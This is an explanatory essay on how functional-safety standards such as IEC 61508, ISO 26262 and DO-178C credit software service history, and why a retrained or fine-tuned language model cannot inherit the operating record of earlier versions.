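# Proven-in-use credit for software, and why new versions of an AI model cannot simply inherit it

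## Why long service counts as evidence that software is safe

A safety standard may treat a component, such as a piece of software, as "proven in use" when its documented service history shows that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for its safety task. The best-known version of this idea is in IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published it in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. Manufacturers certify products against it, and railways, carmakers, process plants and others have sector standards derived from it. A developer who built a product without following such a standard cannot go back and build it again, but may have years of trouble-free operation, which proven-in-use credit allows as evidence. Companies that make language models also have a long record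 of operation, but they change the product every few weeks, which makes it harder to use that record as evidence for the current version.

### What a safety function does

A reactor vessel in a chemical plant may burst if the pressure climbs too high, so the plant has a protective system in addition to its everyday controls. A transmitter measures the pressure and a controller compares the reading with a limit. If the reading is above the limit, the controller commands a valve to close and the reactor shuts down. This is a safety function, a defined action that brings the plant to a safe state when something has gone wrong. In *Functional Safety*, a university textbook chapter, Lundteigen (2026) uses such a pressure trip to show how one line of specification becomes wiring and code. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand divides all such protective systems into detectors, a logic solver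 (one or more computers, for example) and actuating items such as valves or brakes. Most of the software is in the logic solver, though modern sensors often contain some too.

A dangerous failure is one that stops the safety function from working when it is needed, as when the pressure passes the limit and the valve stays open. A valve that closes when the pressure is normal interrupts production but leaves the plant safe. Which failures are dangerous depends on the plant around the component, so only an analysis of the larger system can identify them. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, gives the example of a temperature sensor, where the dangerous failure might be a reading that is wrong by enough, or no reading for some period.

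A demand is any occasion when the plant needs the function. When demands average less than one a year, engineers usually measure the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand from its actual use. When the function acts more often, or all the time, they count dangerous failures per hour instead. IEC 61508 divides both scales into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest.

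| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

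In Lundteigen's example, a function that may fail no more than once in 200 demands, a failure probability of 0.005, falls in SIL 2. If the pressure climbs too high once a year, the vessel goes unprotected about once in 200 years. Read literally, the table also requires a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on the statistics behind the standard, explains that the lower limit only means nobody may claim a lower failure probability. Railway signalling depends on SIL 4, but some industries avoid it altogether because they think such a function is unrealistic to build and run.

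The same chapter notes that IEC 61508 defines the per-demand figure as unavailability, roughly the share of time in which the function cannot act. This definition suits a valve that may have seized since its last test. But a program that runs and gives the wrong answer is still available, so under the strict definition its figure could be zero however often it is wrong. Work on software reliability generally defines the figure as the share of demands on which the response is dangerously wrong or missing.

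### Random faults and systematic faults

Hardware wears out as seals corrode and metal fatigues, and each unit fails at a different time. Engineers call these failures random hardware faults, and records from many similar units give them usable failure rates. A systematic fault is a mistake in design or development. It is present in every copy of the product from the first day and causes failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. A spare transmitter protects against the first one wearing out, but a second copy of the same program makes the same mistake when given the same input. IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic.

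Such a fault can go unnoticed for a long time, which was one reason engineers in the 1980s hesitated to replace hardwired relays with programmable controllers. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses to patients in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults required an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed some practice before they could type fast enough to trigger it. Elsewhere, the code added one to a variable where it should have stored a fixed value. Occasionally the variable overflowed to zero, and the software then skipped its safety checks. Both faults were there from the start. Under Schäbe and Braband's rough assumptions, the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first accident.

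### Why a program that never varies still has a failure probability

Probability applies to software failures even though they are called "systematic". Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that the word describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures happen. If a program failed once on some input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows when an input of that sort will next arrive, and usually nobody knows which inputs they are. Many engineers have nevertheless concluded from the word "systematic" that a program is either right or wrong and that probability doesn't apply. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that thirty years earlier some software experts were hard to persuade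 that it does, and they describe the point as now widely agreed.

Schäbe and Braband turn the thought into a model. A program is a fixed mapping from everything it has received so far to an output. Most input histories lead to correct outputs and a much smaller set leads to wrong ones. The outside world supplies the inputs, in an order nobody controls, and once in a while a history falls in the bad set. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the simplest version of the arithmetic, for a fixed program that starts afresh at each demand:

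PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x)

PFD is the probability of failure on demand, and the sum runs over every possible demand x. P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not. F is deterministic, so all the randomness is in P. Engineers call P the operational profile, which is the range of inputs a system meets in use and how often each kind occurs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) starts from the same quantity to certify programs formally. It collects the inputs on which a deterministic program breaks a stated requirement into a "failure set". The remaining question is how often inputs in real use belong to that set.

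A failure probability depends on both the program and how it is used. Suppose a program fails on only one type of demand, which makes up 1 in 5,000 demands at one plant. Its failure probability there is 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 band. At a plant where that type makes up 1 in 50 demands, the same program has a failure probability of 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band.

The number of faults in a program is therefore also a poor guide to how often it fails. A 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, cited by both Littlewood and Zhao, found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. By Zhao's calculation, removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

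Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that the statistical view assumes the same chance of success at every execution, which real programs often violate. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Another of their programs adds one to a counter each time it runs, works 65,535 times, and fails on the next run because the counter has wrapped round to zero. Both examples are sound, but they violate the assumption that the past record sampled the conditions of the future. The date is an input, and four years without a leap day are no evidence about leap days. The counter is a harder case because the problem builds up inside the program, so many short runs, each with a restart, cannot substitute for one long run. These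 are good reasons to examine what a record contains before relying on it, but it remains uncertain when a bad input will arrive, and a plant's safety analysis needs some measure of that uncertainty.

The standards have not settled the matter. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, does not derive failure rates from the care taken in development. According to Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, IEC 61508 deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failures and instead grades products by a non-numerical "systematic capability". But one of its annexes, which is only guidance, contains a table showing how much failure-free operation supports each SIL.

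### How it was built and how it has behaved

An assessor can trust software because of how its developers built it or because of how it has behaved. IEC 61508 relies mainly on the first, on the reasoning that a careful process leaves few faults behind. The methods become more demanding as the SIL rises. For example, the standard highly recommends strongly typed programming languages at every level, but systematic checking of error-prone code only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Few people have measured how reliable the software from a given process is in operation. Even good measurements would give only an average, and the next product could be much more or less reliable than that. Littlewood considers observed failure behaviour stronger evidence, but even a modest claim takes a great deal of operation to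 support.

The main protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B was judged on both grounds. It ran on software, and the original target was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. After a review of the wider plant, the regulators accepted one in 1,000, largely because of the quality of the production process and extensive analysis of the code. Engineers ran the software through a long series of tests resembling real demands only after the regulators had licensed the reactor. The results supported the one-in-1,000 claim with high confidence, providing quantitative evidence that the earlier judgement about process had lacked.

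Anyone whose software did not come out of such a process can argue that it is safe only from how it has behaved. The supplier in Ladkin's white paper has sold a sensor for years, has plenty of operating data and would much prefer not to change code that works. Schäbe and Braband list others in a similar position, including sellers of off-the-shelf components and firms that want to use a product at a higher SIL than its certificate covers. Daniels and Tudor describe strong lobbying to allow software that follows no standard into safety-critical systems on the strength of its service history, and in aviation a joint American and European committee has the task of writing guidance on using service history this way. The evidence is attractive partly because it seems to be free, since customers have already run the software.

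### What changes when a language model changes

Language models are an extreme case of software without the usual paperwork. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting artificial intelligence. An AI system has no explicit specification apart from its training data, and nobody can review its logic line by line like ordinary code. A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies identifies some ways forward, and work on a formal standard has begun. Meanwhile, a developer who wants to argue that a model is dependable will naturally turn to its record in service.

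A language model takes in text and produces more text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. The code that runs it is fairly short. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers used in calculating every word. The larger models have billions of them. A computer sets the weights through training, without engineers choosing the values. It predicts the next fragment of some existing text, compares the prediction with what follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually add further rounds in which people or programs score the model's answers.

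Retraining means another large run of this process, and it can leave every weight different. Fine-tuning is a smaller job in which the developer continues training the finished weights on a narrower set of examples, perhaps to add a skill or stop an unwanted behavior. Some methods adjust all the weights and others train a small added set, but both change the calculation of every answer, including answers on subjects the new examples didn't cover. A system prompt is a standing instruction in ordinary language that the company deploying the model places before each user's message. Editing it changes the input to every request but not the weights.

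The serving software also commonly picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. This complicates the statistics less than one might expect. Schäbe and Braband treat chance inside a program in the same way as chance in its inputs, and F(x) in the formula above becomes a probability between 0 and 1. Changes to the system are a bigger problem. For Zhao, an assessor evaluates a whole configuration, which includes the weights, the system prompt, the documents the model can retrieve, the filters around it, and the rules for choosing words and routing requests. A reliability claim covers one frozen version of that configuration.

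A model family, meaning successive models that one developer sells under one name, may have answered billions of requests, which by count alone is far more than any row of the SIL table would need. But those requests were spread across many successive versions, and *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, another chapter on the statistics of the standard, counts operating hours only while the software stays exactly the same. A version released this week has a service history of only a few days. What can anyone infer about it from the requests that earlier versions answered?

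## What IEC 61508 requires before software counts as proven in use

IEC 61508 ties service history to one fixed configuration of a product. Part 4 defines proven in use as a demonstration from operating experience "for a specific configuration of an element". An element is any part of a safety system, such as a sensor, a valve or a piece of software. The demonstration must show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough that every safety function using the element reaches its required SIL.

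A supplier earns proven-in-use credit for a specific configuration of a product, not for everything sold under the same name. The credit also depends on the task, because an operating record long enough for a SIL 1 function may be too short for a SIL 2 function. A product that counts as proven in use at one plant may therefore not count at another.

The definition of proven in use refers to faults, but a safety integrity level (SIL) limits dangerous failures. A fault therefore counts against the software only to the extent that it causes dangerous failures in the intended use.

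The standard attaches no probability to systematic failures, but the introduction to the draft third edition of Part 3 (IEC, 2025) allows a developer who has met every requirement to claim the target failure figure. Developers who follow the prescribed process therefore get the figure by convention, while for software developed outside that process, the operating record has to justify it.

### Three routes for software that already exists

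Engineers who build a safety function often want to reuse software from an earlier product. Clause 7.4.2.12 of IEC 61508-3 gives them three ways to show that the software is good enough, called Routes 1S, 2S and 3S, where S stands for "systematic".

Route 1S is for software whose developers followed the standard from the start. The evidence is their development records, including the specification, design documents, reviews and tests. Route 2S is proven in use. Route 3S is for software developed in some other way, which an assessor examines afterwards. The assessor needs a precise specification of what the software must do in its new application, a documented design, and evidence of systematic testing and review of all parts of the design and code. Under Route 3S, a good operating record can replace some of the testing but not the review. On every route, the supplier must also write a safety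 manual that describes the software precisely enough for others to assess a safety function that depends on it.

A language model fits none of these routes easily. Its developer did not build it to the standard, which rules out Route 1S, and nobody can review its weights as Route 3S requires. That leaves Route 2S, but meeting its detailed requirements also takes a good deal of knowledge about the software.

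For proven-in-use requirements, Part 3 of the 2010 edition referred to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, whose rules are sensible. The element must have a restricted and clearly specified function. Any difference between past and intended use requires an impact analysis, which identifies what the difference can affect and therefore which evidence the supplier must renew. Past operation counts as evidence only if people would have detected and reported failures. However, Part 2 deals with complete systems and their hardware, and its opening clause excludes software, so the rules that Part 3 referred software developers to did not officially cover software.

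### The 2016 specification

The IEC made the repair in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a ten-page technical specification numbered TS 61508-3-1. A technical specification has less standing than a full standard, and the IEC publishes one when a committee cannot gather enough support for a standard or when the subject is still developing. The committee intended this one to replace the text on Route 2S at the next revision of Part 3, which has taken ten years.

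The specification covers only SIL 1 and SIL 2, so a program cannot qualify for a SIL 3 function by this route, however long it has run without trouble. Operating experience can still serve as one kind of evidence among several at SIL 3. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors, calls for arguments from use at SIL 3 wherever possible, alongside independent oversight and closer attention to the choice of development techniques. The guide also reproduces an informal three-step scale of rigour from Part 3. Field trials are on the lowest step, which is enough for SIL 1 and SIL 2 under Part 3. For SIL 3, Part 3 recommends methods with objective acceptance criteria where these are available.

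### Inputs, sequences and timing

A supplier that wants to reuse the software of an old pressure trip in a new reactor first needs a description of the software that meets the standard's rules for a safety requirements specification and states how customers used it before. The description covers what the software is supposed to do, such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit, not the individual routines in the code. A company could in principle write such a specification for a language model with a narrow job, such as deciding whether a message reports a gas leak, but it could hardly write one for a general assistant.

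The supplier must also document that the software has already run with every combination of inputs, sequences and timing that will occur in the new reactor. The inputs include data the hardware generates for itself, such as the results of diagnostic checks. Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet for all but the simplest devices. A transmitter that reports pressure as a 12-bit number can send 4,096 different readings, so ten readings in a row can form about 10³⁶ sequences, and no plant will run long enough to produce more than a tiny fraction of them.

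IEC suggests a mathematical partition of the input data, or sorting the inputs into groups. For the pressure trip, the groups might be readings below the limit, readings above it, and readings outside the transmitter's range. The record must then include examples of each group, in each order that matters. This works only if the software treats all members of a group alike. An engineer can usually check that in a pressure trip's code, though IEC warns that analogue inputs and clock signals can make the demonstration difficult. With a language model, nobody can check the groups by reading the program. Two messages with the same meaning may get different answers, and the weights do not show where one group ends and the next begins.

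Sequence and timing are on the list because a harmless set of inputs can become dangerous in a different order or at a different speed. One fault in the Therac-25 depended on how fast the operators typed. In a log of keystrokes without times, the dangerous combination would have looked like one the machine had already handled safely. Engineers usually state a timing relation as a shortest and a longest permitted time, which they can check with established methods.

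IEC points out that hidden internal states can make software behave differently even when its inputs, sequences and timing are completely documented and exactly match those of an earlier run. The overflowing counter in Daniels and Tudor's example is one such state. A separate clause of the specification restricts the reuse of software for this reason.

The supplier may claim credit for only some of the combinations the software handles, but must address the rest under another clause because the code for them is still in the product.

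### The same mix of demands, on the same hardware

A record that contains every kind of demand can still mislead if the mix changes. Suppose that in the old reactor the pressure rose slowly in 990 of 1,000 demands and fast in the other ten. The software handles every slow rise correctly but misses one fast rise in twenty. Its failure probability in the old reactor was therefore 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band, and it had a 60% chance of handling all ten fast rises correctly. In the new reactor, half of the demands are fast rises, so the same software has a failure probability of 0.025, which is in the SIL 1 band.

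To prevent this, IEC 61508 requires each combination to have occurred in past use with the same relative frequency as in the intended use. The supplier must also justify the forecast of how often each will occur. This is difficult because the new plant may not exist yet, so the forecast has to come from an analysis of the process. An error in the forecast weakens the claim even if the old records were kept carefully.

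The specification also requires identical demand profiles and identical hardware, including the processor, memory, clock and the behaviour of the bus, which carries data between components. The hardware matters because two tasks may finish in a different order on a faster processor, so an exact copy of the program can encounter timing that never occurred in its past use. Engineers dispute whether past use has to be identical to the new use or only similar.

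### Complete records, and tests as well

The supplier must have adequate evidence that the documentation is complete. Reports of trouble-free use from some customers are not enough if others replaced faulty units without telling anyone. The requirement applies as much to how records are collected as to what they contain, and a supplier who first considers it after ten years of sales may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

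Even if the record is clean and complete, the specification requires further work on the software together with the hardware it will run on. The supplier must analyse any operating experience with that combination, analyse whether the combination suits the new application, and test it. The suitability analysis covers such things as accuracy, response time, behaviour under overload and the likelihood of human error. Each test needs a goal based on the claimed functions, combinations or frequencies. The supplier then estimates how much confidence the tests provide in each goal and shows that the estimate is appropriate.

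Service history is unlikely to save suppliers the cost of an assessment, because the work needed for a proven-in-use claim includes a proper specification, an account of past and future use, and a planned series of tests. A developer who has all of these is already partway to meeting the requirements of Route 3S.

Part 7 of the standard, an overview of techniques, has a shorter rule of thumb in clause C.2.10.1. The software should have an unchanged specification, at least a year of service in different applications, an operating time that suits the SIL, a known mix of demands, and no safety-related failures. The clause cautions that such a record will seldom be sufficient by itself and warns against crediting functions that the software never had to perform. For example, a period without hardware faults provides no evidence that a self-test routine can detect them.

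A year of operation is the minimum, but a single copy's year is far too little to prove that the software meets even the lowest level. One copy running continuously for a year accumulates 8,760 hours, while the least demanding hourly limit, at SIL 1, allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A supplier can reach a large total by adding up the hours of many copies, and Annex D of Part 7 contains figures for how much operation each level needs. A full year also covers conditions that occur only with the seasons, the annual maintenance shutdown or the end of the financial year, most of which a thousand copies running in parallel for nine hours would miss. A language model that its developer replaces after six weeks could answer a billion requests and still fall short of the one-year minimum.

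### What the third edition changes

A new edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. IEC had the final text of Part 3 by 1 June 2026, and catalogue records show the final votes on Parts 1, 3, 4 and 7 closing on 13 November. The records still list these parts as in development and the 2010 edition as the published one.

According to IEC (2026), the new Part 3 includes the requirements of the 2016 specification and extends them to systematic capability 3 and 4. Systematic capability grades, from 1 to 4, the confidence that an element's developers have avoided or controlled design faults. An element with grade 3 is suitable, in this respect, for functions up to SIL 3. The new edition removes the ceiling at SIL 2, but suppliers must meet further requirements for the higher grades. Software will also no longer depend on a clause that excludes it. The draft of Part 2 (IEC, 2025) keeps Route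 2S for systems and hardware in clause 7.4.10.

IEC (2026) describes a revision of the guidance in Part 7, Annex D, with new wording, explanations and examples. Part 3 gains requirements on regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to find cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. These tests can show that a change did not break the cases in the test set, but passing them does not let engineers count the old version's operating hours toward the new one.

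The 2025 draft of Part 3 also has a clause on usage history for tools for building safety software, such as compilers. A language model that writes code for a pressure trip has a different role from one that decides when to close a valve, because engineers can examine and test the code before it goes into service. Anyone relying on a model's record has to say which role it covers.

### Where artificial intelligence fits

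The third edition deals with AI mainly by sorting it into classes and referring to other documents. IEC (2026) lists three new "software technology classes" among the definitions in Part 4. The idea goes back to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report with the number TR 5469, which classifies AI technology by how far engineers can develop and review it with the methods they have:

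- In class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient.
- In class II, they are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- In class III, engineers cannot identify such methods.

IEC (2026) mentions a clarification of AI in the scope of Part 1 and refers readers to external guidance for the rest. The draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment applies the standard to class I, and to class II only in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list class III. A note adds that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a computer could have a SIL while the class III model running on it had none. The draft of Part 3 that BSI published is less clear, because it mentions classes II and III together without explaining how the standard applies to them.

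A large language model that makes a safety decision itself looks like class III on these definitions. ISO/IEC list several problems with verifying AI systems, all of which apply to a general-purpose language model: nobody has a specification in advance, engineers cannot separate one behaviour from the rest, tests cover only a limited part of the possible inputs, and the system's behaviour is hard to predict. A developer could try to argue for class II in a narrow role, such as sorting short messages from a fixed set of sensors into two categories. They would need to find methods that provide the missing assurance, probably extensive statistical testing of one frozen version.

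TS 22440 may make such arguments easier to assess. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, says the first part of TS 22440 sets requirements for three arrangements: AI used inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from a system that uses AI, and AI used to design and verify safety functions. BSI adds that the document applies to all types of AI technology, with specific details on machine learning. Proven-in-use credit fits the second arrangement most easily. If an ordinary pressure trip can override an AI controller, the supplier can base the claim on the trip's service history without using the controller's.

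### An argument with four premises

The developer of a language model therefore has little prospect of getting formal credit under IEC 61508. But the reasoning behind the rules applies to any kind of software. Anyone who argues that a system is dependable because it has performed well so far needs the same four conditions to hold, whether or not a standard requires them.

| Condition | What the developer must show | What may happen otherwise |
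|---|---|---|
| The same item | The version going into service is the version that produced the record | The new version fails on inputs that the old one handled |
| The same use | The intended use has the same operational profile as the past use | Inputs that were rare or absent become common |
| Enough service | The record is long enough for the level claimed | A poor system has a clean record by luck |
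| Failures that would have been noticed | The people who kept the record would have detected and recorded dangerous failures | A poor system has a clean record because nobody looked |

If all four premises are true, the developer can conclude that dangerous failures are unlikely enough for the intended task. The conclusion is still only probable, because even a long record of safe operation can be due to luck, and the assessor has to decide how much of that risk to accept.

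The formula for the probability of failure on demand shows why the argument needs each premise. P describes the use, and F describes the program's response. Keeping the same item keeps F fixed, and keeping the same use keeps P fixed, so the past and future failure probabilities are equal. To estimate that probability, the developer also needs enough observations and a reliable way to recognise failures among them. If F or P has changed, the failure probability might still be as low as before, or lower, but the developer needs further evidence to show it.

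Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing another. Ten times as many requests will give a better estimate of how often the old version failed, but they will not show how often the new one will fail. More requests also will not help if users rarely report a certain kind of wrong answer, because the record will keep missing it at the same rate.

The conditions can also fail together. Retraining a model changes the item, so the count of its service starts again from zero. If the new model is more capable, people may give it harder or riskier work, which changes the use. If its mistakes are more plausible than the old model's, the users and automatic checks that caught the old mistakes may miss the new ones.

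## How other industries credit service history, and what they say about changes

Several other industries have their own rules for crediting service history. ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 61511 for process plants and EN 50129 for railways are derived from IEC 61508. DO-178C, for aircraft software, was developed separately, and eleven nuclear regulators and technical bodies from nine countries have agreed a common position. The schemes differ widely on how much service history a supplier needs, but much less on what happens when the product changes.

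### What earns credit

Carmakers work to the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe as the baseline for production vehicles in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Its proven-in-use rules, in Clause 14 of Part 8, apply to a "candidate", a product whose definition and conditions of use are identical to those of a product already in operation, or have "a very high degree of commonality" with them (ISO, 2018). A successful proven-in-use argument replaces some of the development steps that the standard would otherwise require. According to Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, candidates can come from other vehicle models, other safety-related industries or a supplier's catalogue, but a carmaker may bypass the whole development process only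 in exceptional cases.

In process plants the equivalent term is "prior use", and the plant operator makes the case instead of the manufacturer, which is sensible because the operator's maintenance staff see the failures. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence the operator needs: a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, a record of device hours, evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable, evidence about the manufacturer's quality management, and a record of every firmware revision. A supplier may do the assessment, but the operator remains responsible for it. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, says the advantage of prior use is that, with enough verifiable experience from very similar applications, nobody has to show that the manufacturer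 used IEC 61508's techniques for avoiding systematic faults.

DO-178C leaves more to negotiation. An applicant who cannot produce some of the development evidence may offer product service history instead, if it gives equivalent assurance. The applicant must set out the argument in the certification plan, including how to count service hours, how to define an error, and what error rate is acceptable. The certification authority may then grant some credit. EN 50129 is simpler, and treats "high confidence demonstrated by use" as one of several methods for supporting a safety case.

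Nuclear regulators give operating experience the least weight. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) allows operating experience the kind of credit that a factory or site test would earn, but rules it out as evidence of good design. The plant operator must show that the functions, input ranges and data rates match those of the installations that supplied the data, and that the people collecting the data missed no safety-significant faults. Experience from non-safety uses generally earns no credit.

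Existing software in a reactor's safety system must also undergo the same analysis of the finished product as new software. If it has no specification, engineers must reverse-engineer one. The regulators state that their positions apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. A language model would therefore need an analysis of its weights as well as a relevant record, and would face the same obstacle as under Route 3S.

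### How much service each scheme requires

Only the car and railway standards give figures. ISO 26262, the car standard, ties its figures to four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. A carmaker assigns the level by rating how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether an ordinary driver could avoid the harm.

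For each level, the standard limits the rate of "observable incidents", which are reported failures that the candidate caused and that could have compromised safety. Engineers usually quote the limits as follows, with the incident-free service needed to support each one:

- ASIL D allows one incident per billion hours, which takes 1.2 billion hours to support.
- ASIL C and ASIL B both allow one per 100 million hours, which takes 120 million hours.
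- ASIL A allows one per 10 million hours, which takes 12 million hours.

Schildbach gives the usual limits for ASIL D and C, but his limits for B and A are ten times looser. Those looser limits are probably wrong. He reports the standard's separate targets for random hardware failures as 10 per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 per billion at both C and B. The usual proven-in-use limits are exactly a tenth of those targets at all three levels, but his limit for B is not. At ASIL A, his limit would reduce the service needed from 12 million hours to 1.2 million.

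Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chipmaker's guide for engineers, explains how the standard gets from a limit to a number of hours:

t_service = t_MTTF × χ²(CL; 2f + 2) / 2

Here t_MTTF is the average time between incidents that the supplier wants to demonstrate, such as a billion hours for ASIL D, f is the number of incidents in the record, and CL is the required confidence level. The supplier looks up χ², the chi-squared value, in a statistical table for that confidence level and 2f + 2 degrees of freedom. ISO 26262 requires 70% confidence, which gives a χ² of 2.41 for a record with no incidents. Half of that is about 1.2, and multiplying it by a billion hours gives the 1.2 billion hours.

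A confidence level of 70% is low for a safety claim. A candidate whose true incident rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of completing the required hours without an incident. At the 95% level in IEC 61508's guidance, that chance would be 5%, and supporting a limit of one failure per 10 million hours would take 30 million hours instead of 12 million.

The total is still very large at the upper levels. If each car runs for 400 hours a year, a million cars would take three years to reach 1.2 billion hours. Each car must also exceed an average year's driving before its hours count, so a manufacturer cannot reach the total with a huge fleet in its first few months on the road.

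Carmakers also have to work out how far their products have been driven. Schlummer (2012), a German doctoral thesis on proven-in-use arguments for cars, examined the standard's requirements and proposed an alternative based on how a product behaves in the field. Its worked example includes separate mileage distributions for 49 variants of one car series. A developer that serves a language model from its own computers can count requests much more easily than a carmaker can determine mileage, but the count does not show how many answers were wrong.

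The railway figure is far smaller. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the 2003 edition of EN 50129 recommended a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment, including a safety analysis. About 57 units running continuously would accumulate a million hours in two years. Schäbe and Braband point out that the standard does not explain these numbers further, and statistics alone cannot justify them. Even at the carmakers' 70% confidence, a million hours without failure supports a rate of about 1.2 failures per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band. A SIL 4 function may fail no more than once in 100 million hours. The recommendation makes sense only if most of the confidence comes from other evidence, such as the safety analysis and the development process.

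The other three schemes have no minimum number of hours. In aviation, the number required depends on how critical the software is, how closely the old environment matches the new one, and how much of the missing development evidence the record has to replace. The process industry's rules require a record of device hours but leave the operator to judge whether it is long enough. The nuclear regulators list what to collect, including the number and types of demands and the time since the last release. They also note that protection systems may act too rarely to build up much experience, and advise extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

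### What a change does to the credit

Suppose a manufacturer of pressure transmitters releases new firmware that adds a language to the display menu. The device has a good service record over ten years, and the code that measures pressure has not changed. Under the nuclear position, experience with the old version remains valid only if an impact analysis shows that later releases have not affected the parts that the operator wants to credit. The analysis must also cover indirect effects. For example, a longer menu might use processor time or memory that the measuring code needs. If it does not, and the menu and measuring code exchange no data, the operator has a good case for keeping the record. If the new firmware changes how the device filters its pressure readings, the old record no longer supports a claim about the readings.

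ISO 26262 has a similar test, which covers both changes to what a candidate does and changes only to how it is built, such as a bug fix or a new compiler. The supplier has to analyse whether the change could affect safety. In the worked example in ISO (2012), this analysis comes before the comparison with the target values, which is the right order because hours of service from before the change may not count. A manufacturer that loses the credit may not have to repeat the whole development process, since ISO (2018) allows it to tailor the work to the change.

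Carmakers use calibration data, such as an engine's idle speed or a code for left-hand drive, to adjust software after building it. These values contain no executable code, but under ISO 26262 a new value still counts as a change to the candidate if it affects behaviour that could compromise safety. By the same reasoning, a developer who edits a language model's system prompt cannot keep the credit just because the weights are the same.

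For process plants, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires operators to identify each prior-use device by its revision number and to manage changes formally. When the manufacturer changes the device, someone has to assess how significant the change is and justify the continued use of the old evidence. An operator without firmware records may not know that the device has changed.

DO-178C requires applicants to identify the changes made during the service period and analyse their effects. A long series of corrections can count against the product, since it suggests that the software was not yet stable while it was accumulating service hours. Uncontrolled changes to the executable code may invalidate the whole service record. The railway recommendation for SIL 3 and SIL 4 requires detailed documentation even of minor changes, but does not state which changes end the credit. Schäbe and Braband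 are stricter, and conclude from the statistics that a component usually has to count as a different one after a bug fix.

Engineers disagree about what should happen after a failure. Analog Devices notes that the automotive formula works for any number of failures, while some people insist that the supplier should fix the cause and start counting service hours again. Suppose an ASIL D candidate has its first incident after a billion hours. The required total then rises to about 2.4 billion hours, so the unchanged product needs another 1.4 billion without a second incident. A corrected product that starts from zero needs 1.2 billion, so leaving a known dangerous fault in place would not save time in this case.

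Crediting service history depends on knowing whether the software has changed. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that a supplier may change the software in a smart sensor, or replace a conventional device with one that contains software, without the buyer knowing. Plant operators must take practicable steps to make sure that nobody passes off a changed version as identical. A company that uses a language model over the internet has the same problem if the developer can update the model without changing its name.

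### Where the schemes agree and where they differ

| Scheme | What earns credit | Service required | Effect of a modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Field data on an identical or very similar candidate | 12 million to 1.2 billion hours without incident, depending on the ASIL | Credit survives if analysis shows no effect on safety |
| IEC 61511 (process plants) | The operator's own records from similar applications | No fixed figure | The operator must assess the change and justify keeping the evidence |
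| DO-178C (aircraft) | A relevant, controlled record that gives equivalent assurance | Agreed case by case | Applicants must analyse each change; uncontrolled changes may end the credit |
| EN 50129, 2003 edition (railways) | High confidence demonstrated by use, alongside other methods | A million hours and two years for SIL 3 and SIL 4 | Suppliers must document even minor changes |
| Nuclear common position | Relevant experience, credited only as a test result | No fixed figure | Old experience counts only for parts that later releases did not affect |

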